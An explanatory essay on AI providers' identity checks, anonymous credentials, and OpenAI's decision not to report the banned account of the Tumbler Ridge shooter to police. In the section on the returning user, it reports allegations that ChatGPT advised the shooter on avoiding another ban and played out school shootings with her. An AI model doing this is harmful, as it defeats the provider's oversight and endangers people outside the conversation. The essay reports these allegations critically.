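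Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and was meant to let them appeal instead of being suspended outright (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). If Anthropic uses the checks this way, they help people who would otherwise have lost their accounts. But the help page already described wider uses, including routine checks, and the new policy lets Anthropic ask for ID "in certain circumstances" without limiting these to flagged accounts.

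In November, many Russian media outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), for example, described the rules taking effect on 12 November as stricter. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) disputed this after finding that the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported regions page were identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

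The rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China. They also exclude companies registered there, including their employees in other countries, and companies anywhere controlled by people or organisations from those regions. Anthropic had announced the ownership rule earlier, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, and set the threshold at more than 50% direct or indirect ownership. One of its reasons was that such companies could use Claude to develop competing models through distillation.

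None of these rules mentions citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris may use Claude, but a French citizen who works in a Chinese company's Paris office may not.

### Closures after a passport check

In late October, holders of Russian passports began complaining on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded their documents. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it closed his account. He said the company gave no explanation.

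Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One in Georgia published an email that he said came from Anthropic's security team. It said that automated systems had detected many signs of policy violations on his account and that staff had then confirmed the findings, but it did not specify which rule he had broken. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the email's authenticity or established that nationality alone had caused any of the bans.

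Chinese passport holders reported more varied outcomes. One told EconoTimes that they passed a check on 31 October, then faced a second one on 12 November and lost their account. Others passed and kept using Claude. This suggests that Anthropic has no simple rule against Chinese passports, though it may have treated Russian ones differently or changed its practice during those weeks.

Anthropic had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them, and by 12 November it had not said how many users it had checked or how many accounts it had closed. Even hundreds of complaints would not be enough to estimate how often a Russian passport leads to a ban, because people who lose an account usually have more reason to post about it than people who pass the check.

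Anthropic may treat a passport as evidence of location when it has no better evidence. This would fit Meduza's report that the ban also affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit in another country. Anthropic may also have asked these users for ID because it had already flagged them for something else, such as connecting through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. In that case, the passport would have been only the last of several signs.

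A passport is poor evidence for most of the rules Anthropic needs to enforce.

| Anthropic's question | What a passport shows |
|---|---|
| Is the user in a supported region? | Which country the person is a citizen of, but not where they are |
| Is the user's employer registered in an unsupported region? | Nothing |
| Does someone in an unsupported region control the company? | Nothing |
| Is the user at least 18? | Yes or no |
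| Has Anthropic banned this person before? | Often, if Anthropic can compare it with earlier records |

Suppose Anthropic checks 1,000 flagged users with Russian passports and 900 of them live in Russia. If it closes every account, it will be right about those 900 but will also exclude 100 people whom its rules allow to use Claude. It could avoid many of these mistakes by asking for a visa or proof of address before closing an account, but it would then be collecting more private documents.

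The speed of the reported closures may conflict with Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company says it does not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects through automated processing alone. If an account closes within seconds of a passport upload, either a person had already reviewed the case and the passport decided the outcome, or nobody reviewed it. Anthropic could argue that losing a chatbot is not significant enough for the promise to apply, but a programmer who loses a paid work tool mid-project may disagree.

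Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow or limit their access, before suspending or closing the account. A temporary limit would suit someone who may simply have the wrong passport, but it would work less well against a reseller, who could use the extra days to move customers to other accounts.

### What the checks cost honest users

Some people have no acceptable document. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, although many of them probably also lack internet access. The rules also exclude people whose ID is in the wrong form, such as a temporary paper driving licence issued while a lost one is being replaced. Users told EconoTimes that when Anthropic asked for a second ID, they could not change the document type they had selected, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

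Wrong decisions can also be hard to correct. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* describes a user in mainland China who had used Claude for over a year and expected Anthropic to notice their location eventually. Anthropic banned the user, but the reason it gave was that they seemed to be under 18. The location rule may have justified the ban, but the user would have had to appeal the mistake about their age. A Russian user whose appeal failed could still export his conversations.

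According to Anthropic's share prospectus, cited in the same article, about 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had violated its policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers all kinds of violations and customers, so it doesn't measure how many people Anthropic banned over location. But it shows that strict enforcement costs Anthropic a lot of money, which is some evidence that the company doesn't ban people carelessly to save itself trouble.

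Users who pass every check may still become more careful about what they ask Claude or tell it about their illnesses, debts, affairs and political opinions. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance. Most of those readers presumably had lawful reasons for their interest. The effect on Claude's users may be weaker, because an ID check at one company is a smaller shock than news of mass surveillance. Nobody seems to have measured it. The user TMTPost reported on at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid attention, but that user had an actual violation to hide.

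In response to privacy concerns, Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs and encrypts the data. On its help page, it also says it shares the data with nobody outside Persona except in response to valid legal process. But its July privacy policy also allows it to share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, to address fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its own terms. A user who reads only the help page could therefore misunderstand when Anthropic may reveal their name.

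Users get some protection from the split between the companies, because a thief would have to break into both Persona and Anthropic to get their passport numbers and face images along with their conversations. But many paying users have already given Anthropic their names with their card details, so a thief who stole their conversations might be able to identify them anyway. For these users, the ID check mainly adds a second place from which someone can steal their data, and the data there includes their faces, which can't be replaced like a stolen card.

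In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced a breach in which attackers might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. A customer service contractor, 5CA, had used the photos to review appeals from people whose age was in dispute. Discord blamed 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems. The users had sent their IDs to get a decision corrected, much as flagged Claude users do, and the companies' disagreement left them unsure which one had failed to protect them.

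Conversations can also pass legally to a new owner. Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Users had told the chatbots a great deal about themselves, and state attorneys general objected to the sale of those conversations, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the platform, subject to court approval, and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

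Anthropic promises that it does not sell users' data, but its privacy policy says that it will disclose personal data as part of a merger, bankruptcy or similar transaction. Users cannot know who will own their records in ten years, and a new owner could do them more harm with records that include verified names. Deleting IDs soon after a check would reduce this risk, but it would also make it harder for Anthropic to recognise a banned person who came back.

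### Proving a fact without giving a name

Anthropic usually needs to know only that a user is an adult, is in a supported country, and hasn't already been banned, not what the user's name is. Cryptographers have developed anonymous credentials, which let a person prove facts like these without revealing anything else.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues applied the idea to telling people from AI systems in *Personhood credentials* (2024). They propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, may give each person only one credential. Services must be unable to trace a person's activity from one site to another, even if they share records with each other and the issuer.

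Take a user named Nadia, who wants a Claude account. In a simplified system, assuming that Anthropic accepted such credentials, the process would work like this:

1. **Issue.** Nadia shows her passport to the issuer, which checks that she doesn't already have a credential. Her phone creates a long secret number, *s*, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it, rather like someone signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer knows that Nadia has a credential but does not know her number.
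2. **Proof.** When Nadia opens the account, her phone sends Anthropic a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces Anthropic that the phone holds a number with a valid signature, without revealing the number or the signature. Each proof looks different, so Anthropic and the issuer cannot find Nadia by comparing records.
3. **Limit.** Her phone also computes a pseudonym, *P* = *F*(*s*, "Anthropic"), and proves that it did so correctly. The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from *P* to *s*. If Nadia tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same *P* and Anthropic can refuse her. At OpenAI, she would have a different pseudonym, and the two companies could not tell that both belong to her.

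This would let Anthropic ban Nadia without knowing who she is, and she could not get back in with a new email address or payment card. Anthropic could also still monitor her history of requests. The issuer could certify other facts along with *s*, such as that the user is over 18. If New Zealand's government certified that the Russian programmer lived there, the certificate would be better proof than his passport that he meets Anthropic's location rule, and it would not reveal his nationality. Anthropic would still need other evidence to apply its employer and ownership rules.

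The limit on accounts per person depends on the number of issuers. If Anthropic accepted credentials from five issuers that did not compare their lists, each person could have five accounts, and the attacker who needed 20 people in the earlier example would need only four. Lost phones cause a similar problem. If the issuer gives Nadia a new secret number to replace one lost with her phone, she also gets a new pseudonym, so a banned user could get back in by reporting a lost phone. Adler and colleagues suggest letting credentials expire, which also limits how long a stolen one is useful.

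*How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006), by Jan Camenisch, Susan Hohenberger and colleagues, describes a more private system, in which a person can use a credential anonymously up to a fixed number of times in each period. Suppose a provider allows 100 requests a day. For request number *i*, Nadia's phone computes a serial number, *F*(*s*, day, *i*), and proves that *i* is between 1 and 100. To send a 101st request, the phone would have to reuse a value of *i*, and the provider would notice the repeated serial number. Until then, the provider cannot tell whether any two of her requests came from the same person.

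That is excellent for privacy, but it would disable stateful detection. Users of a service with high-risk capabilities would probably have to accept a pseudonym so that the provider could at least keep a history of their activity.

### Who could lift the anonymity

If a credential hides Nadia's identity from the provider, the provider can still block her pseudonym after an attack, but it can't name her in a lawsuit or give her name to the police.

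Camenisch and colleagues' system can reveal a name automatically, but only if a user exceeds the limit. With each request, the phone also sends the result of a small calculation:

*v* = *u* + *R* × *k*

Here, *u* is a number that identifies Nadia in the issuer's records, *R* is a random number that the provider chooses, and *k* is a secret number that changes with each serial number. If *u* is 7,000, *k* is 12 and the provider chooses *R* = 5, the provider receives 7,060. That doesn't reveal *u*, because the provider doesn't know *k*, and any value of *u* would fit some value of *k*. But if Nadia reuses the serial number and the provider now chooses *R* = 9, it receives 7,108. The result has gone up by 48 while *R* has gone up by 4, so *k* must be 12 and *u* must be 7,000. Real systems apply the same principle with far larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that is much harder to reverse.

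This works because software can recognise the 101st request without any judgement, which it cannot do for an attack. If Nadia breaks into a hospital's network using only 50 requests, she never repeats a serial number and her name stays hidden. A person or organisation has to decide that her requests were part of a crime, and then needs a way to find out who she is.

A designer can make attacks traceable by having Nadia's phone attach her name in encrypted form. The phone proves that the encrypted name is the one the issuer verified, but only a separate body, such as a court's technical office, has the key to read it. After an attack, the provider would send that body the encrypted name to identify the user. Nadia then has to trust the body with the key, rather than Anthropic or Persona, to protect her anonymity. To make abuse harder, the designer can divide the key among five organisations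 and require any three to agree before a name is decrypted.

Encrypting users' names and splitting the key among several organisations would protect honest users better than giving every provider a copy of their passport, since a breach at the provider would reveal no names. But a government that wanted to identify its critics could put pressure on the organisations that hold the key, and a thief who obtained enough parts of the key could identify every user whose encrypted name had leaked. In countries where the courts are not independent, a credential that nobody can trace back to a name may be the only safe one for a dissident, even though it protects attackers equally well.

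Opening the credential may also identify the wrong person. If Nadia had rented hers to someone else, the court would learn Nadia's name, and investigators would still have to find out who sent the requests.

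## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's banned ChatGPT account

A provider that can identify the person behind an account still has to decide when to tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, after its systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada over conversations about gun violence. It closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia.

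### What OpenAI knew and did

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban and the decision not to refer her to the police. Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave its account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and staff had then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public,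 OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told the police.

Van Rootselaar misused ChatGPT but did not mount a technical attack on it, such as stealing a key or copying the model, and the people she harmed were not OpenAI's customers. The case still tests whether linking activity to an account leads to consequences for the user, because OpenAI had already passed the stages at which many investigations fail. It had noticed her, read her conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban.

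### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's process has five steps, and O'Leary's letter promised changes to most of them.

| Step | What happened | What OpenAI changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | A system that scans for misuse detected the account in June 2025 | Periodic reviews of how sensitive the system should be |
| Human review | Staff found a violation, but no credible and imminent planning | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
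| Ban | OpenAI closed the account | No change announced |
| Detection of a returning user | The system for finding repeat violators missed the second account | Better detection, with priority for the most dangerous users |
| Report to police | None until after the attack | More flexible criteria and a direct contact with Canadian police |

The events of the human review are disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that victims allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

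Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that politics and public relations play no part in such decisions. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not directly address whether the investigators recommended a report.

The answer affects what OpenAI should fix. If the investigators wanted to call the police and someone overruled them, the main problem was who made the final decision, and a lower threshold for calling the police might not have helped. If they applied the rule as written and concluded that the case didn't meet the threshold, the problem was the rule.

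### The threshold before and after

In June 2025, OpenAI reported a user only if it found planning that was credible and imminent. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

OpenAI's official wording has hardly changed. In April 2026, the company still said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has changed how much evidence it needs to conclude that such a risk exists, but outsiders can't see this from the wording.

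Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data to prevent serious harm. This is broader than OpenAI's threshold because the harm does not have to be imminent. But the policy does not commit Anthropic to reporting anyone, and users cannot tell from it which conversations would lead to a call to the police.

It is reasonable to require imminence, since many people write about violence because they are angry, fascinated or working on a novel, and the police can do little about a violent fantasy that breaks no law. The rule's weakness is that reviewers judge the danger once, when it may still be growing. A US criminal complaint made public in October 2026 alleges that Van Rootselaar discussed preparations for the shooting with a man in Washington state from November 2025 onwards, about five months after the ban. The reviewers in June may therefore have been right that no attack was imminent.

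O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work seems to have begun before the attack. A provider that lowers its threshold can apply it to recent bans as well as new flags. It has banned far fewer users for violent activity than it has to monitor, and reviewers have already looked at many of those cases. O'Leary does not mention in the letter whether OpenAI reviewed earlier bans under the new criteria.

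### Why most flags are wrong

When dangerous users are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 dangerous users and about 1 million harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

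This is called the base-rate problem. Harmless people outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a detector with a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. A provider that sent every flag to the police would report about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. Reviewing roughly a million flagged cases at ten minutes each would take 168,000 hours, or a year's work for about 84 people. A company with a billion users can afford to hire them. It is harder to decide how sure the reviewers should be before they report someone.

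Suppose lenient reviewers report 80% of the dangerous users they see and 2% of the harmless ones, while strict reviewers, who want clear evidence of a plan, report 20% of the dangerous users and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| Group | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
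| Reported by lenient reviewers | 7,200 | 20,000 | 26% |
| Reported by strict reviewers | 1,800 | 500 | 78% |

The strict reviewers are usually right when they call the police, but they have read the conversations of 7,200 dangerous users without reporting them. The lenient reviewers miss only 1,800 dangerous users but make 20,000 mistaken reports. OpenAI has become more lenient by adopting more flexible criteria, though nobody outside the company knows how much more.

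These results depend on how common dangerous users are, which nobody knows. If 1 user in a million is dangerous, instead of 1 in 100,000, the lenient reviewers still report 20,000 harmless users but only 720 dangerous ones, so about 3% of the reports are correct. A dangerous user also won't necessarily attack anyone. If one in a thousand dangerous users would go on to kill somebody, the 27,200 reports in the original example would include about seven people who would kill.

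### What human review cannot repair

Reviewers never see the 1,000 dangerous users the detector misses. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch some of them, but it would also send the reviewers many more harmless conversations.

Reviewers also read the same text that misled the detector. A novelist and a would-be killer may ask ChatGPT to write the same scene, and a dangerous user can claim to be a novelist. A person may judge tone and context better than software, but the conversation often omits the deciding facts, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate.

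The police may know those facts. The RCMP had answered several mental health calls about Van Rootselaar, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had seized guns from her home in the previous two years. It later returned the guns to their lawful owner. OpenAI knew what she had written but probably none of this, and the police had no access to the conversations. If the RCMP had seen them, it could have compared them with its own records and might have taken them more seriously than OpenAI did.

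Human review reduces users' privacy even when it leads to no report. In the example, someone at the company or one of its contractors would read the conversations of a million harmless users. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from people who say it did too little about conversations it had reviewed.

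### A user who returned

OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found that account only after her name was public. It may have found the account just by searching for her name, in which case it already had the information to connect the two accounts. It may also have used other details that emerged after the attack.

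A banned user who opens a second account undetected regains access and starts with an empty history, so stateful detection cannot use anything from before the ban. A provider could avoid this by leaving a worrying account open and watching it closely, but the model would then keep answering someone the company considered too dangerous to serve.

In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar advice on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If the report is right, the model's advice undermined the work of OpenAI's enforcement team. OpenAI can partly fix this by training the model to refuse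 such questions, which doesn't require identifying the user.

Identity checks like Anthropic's would make a second account harder to open, though they also shut out some honest users. Even a perfect check would only have kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She could have used another company's chatbot or an open-weight model, and she did not need a chatbot to carry out the attack. A ban protects the service from the user, but someone who can act outside the service, such as the police, has to know about the danger to protect people elsewhere. A police report also stays on file when the user opens a new account.

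### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). This is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

The best argument for the province's claim is that a report from OpenAI in June might have led the police to keep the guns they had seized. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the police had returned the guns about a month before the shooting. If so, the report would have been on file when they made that decision. It is less clear whether keeping the guns would have stopped the attack. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing in November alleged that the police had returned a gun that the shooter later used.

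The police records also weaken the province's claim. The RCMP already knew that a young person with serious mental health problems lived in a home with guns, and that knowledge did not prevent the attack. Officers who received the June conversations might have visited the home, found no crime and left. A report could also have led to treatment or closer attention from her family, but nobody can now say how likely any of these outcomes was.

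### Lawsuits and a new bill

The parents of a girl critically wounded at the school filed the first lawsuit on 9 March, according to The Associated Press (2026). The families of seven victims sued in California in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to warn the police and of aiding the attack. In an apology reported by CJDC-TV, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement to the account.

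An amended complaint focuses more on what ChatGPT did. It alleges that Van Rootselaar had played out a school shooting dozens of times with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. Any exchanges on the second account could not have influenced the decision in June 2025, but they would be evidence that OpenAI's detection failed again after the ban.

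British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province wants damages, partly to help pay for a new school and mental health care, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

Microsoft sued people who had misused its service, but in these cases the victims are suing the provider. If they win because OpenAI flagged the account and didn't report it, some providers might decide to monitor less, since a company that never looks for dangerous users can't be accused of ignoring what it found. A court could avoid this by also holding companies responsible for failing to look, but it would then have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

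The federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed it but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The first version, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

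This could help someone who is undecided, and it doesn't require the company to identify the user or tell anyone, but it relies on the user accepting the help. A person who wants to keep talking about an attack may learn to phrase it as fiction.

The bill also requires social media companies to have a plan that describes their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, so a company may have no criteria. A company that does notify the police must tell the regulator how often it did so, which agencies it told and in what circumstances. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes the bill as still in committee at the start of December.

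### When the police ask for the records

Police can also start with a suspect and ask the provider for that person's conversations. In the United States, they can usually get account details such as a name or payment record with a subpoena, but they generally need a judge's warrant for the conversations.

In a case that became public in October 2025, US homeland security investigators were talking undercover to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The investigators then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over information about the suspect's ChatGPT account. The prompts were harmless, so even an excellent detector of dangerous requests would have had no reason to flag them. They were useful because the investigators already had other evidence against the person who wrote them.

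Police who start with a suspect largely avoid the base-rate problem. They don't have to search a billion users for someone dangerous, and to get a warrant they must convince a judge that they have grounds to suspect that person. But in the months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, the RCMP had no known reason to ask whether Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT, so a warrant could have helped only after the attack.

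The provider must also still have the records. In February 2026, OpenAI could tell the police about an account it had closed eight months earlier. If it had deleted everything about the account after 30 days, as it does by default with API abuse-monitoring logs, the police would have learned much less.

Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had already given information to the police, but they were investigating a murder, while the province was preparing a lawsuit. The province can now use the lawsuit to demand the records, and a court can decide which ones OpenAI must hand over.

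On 3 December, Canada's Senate passed Bill C-22, which would change the rules on "lawful access" to electronic data, and sent it back to the House of Commons with modest amendments. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that before passing the bill, senators rejected a proposal to stop the government from forcing providers to decrypt information or weaken encryption. Encryption protects chatbot users less than users of private messaging apps, because the provider's computers normally have to read a request to answer it. How long the provider keeps conversations matters more to chatbot users than encryption does.

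### Should providers report more people?

Supporters of wider reporting argue that companies should not decide alone what to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody examines these companies' safety systems except people who profit from them. Marple wants a legal duty to report violent threats. Such a duty would take the decision away from executives who might worry about headlines, and it would apply equally to companies that now report less than OpenAI.

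Therapists in some places already have a similar legal duty. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and usually knows who might be harmed, while an AI provider often has only a few pages of text, which may be fiction. OpenAI's new criteria don't require the user to mention a target, so they may lead to reports in cases where a therapist would have no clear duty to act.

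Following up the reports would burden the police less than it might seem. If officers spent four hours on each of the 27,200 reports from the lenient reviewers, they would spend about 109,000 hours a year, the work of some 54 full-time officers worldwide. Following up every flag from the detector would take about 2,000 officers, which is another reason to have people review the flags first.

The harm to people reported by mistake is more serious. In the example, the police would question 20,000 harmless people about something they wrote in private. For most, the visit might only be unpleasant, but a visit by armed officers can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they are afraid to tell anyone else. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may tell no one, and the chatbot could not persuade them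 to get help.

Penalties for failing to report would probably lead to more mistaken reports. An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34 argues that unclear duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of global revenue, give AI companies a strong incentive to be cautious. A company that faces a large fine for missing a dangerous user and none for reporting a harmless one will report almost anyone it is unsure about. Canada's Department of Justice, in *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects.

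A duty to report would also work differently from country to country. Canadians can challenge the police in independent courts. But if OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to report dangerous users to the police in every country where the companies operate, some governments would count their critics as dangerous.

A narrower duty might cover only cases in which trained reviewers believe a user may seriously hurt someone, without requiring a date or a named victim. The reviewers could decide without executives' approval, and the law could protect a company from lawsuits over a careful decision either way. This duty would probably have covered the June 2025 account, if the victims are right about what OpenAI's investigators concluded.

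Setting such a threshold well requires knowing how often reports turn out to be justified, and only the police can supply that figure. C-34's reporting rules for social media companies would show how many times a company contacted the police, but not what the officers found. If the police told providers which reports had identified a real threat, reviewers could learn from their mistakes, and legislators could replace the assumed percentages in calculations like the one above with measured ones.
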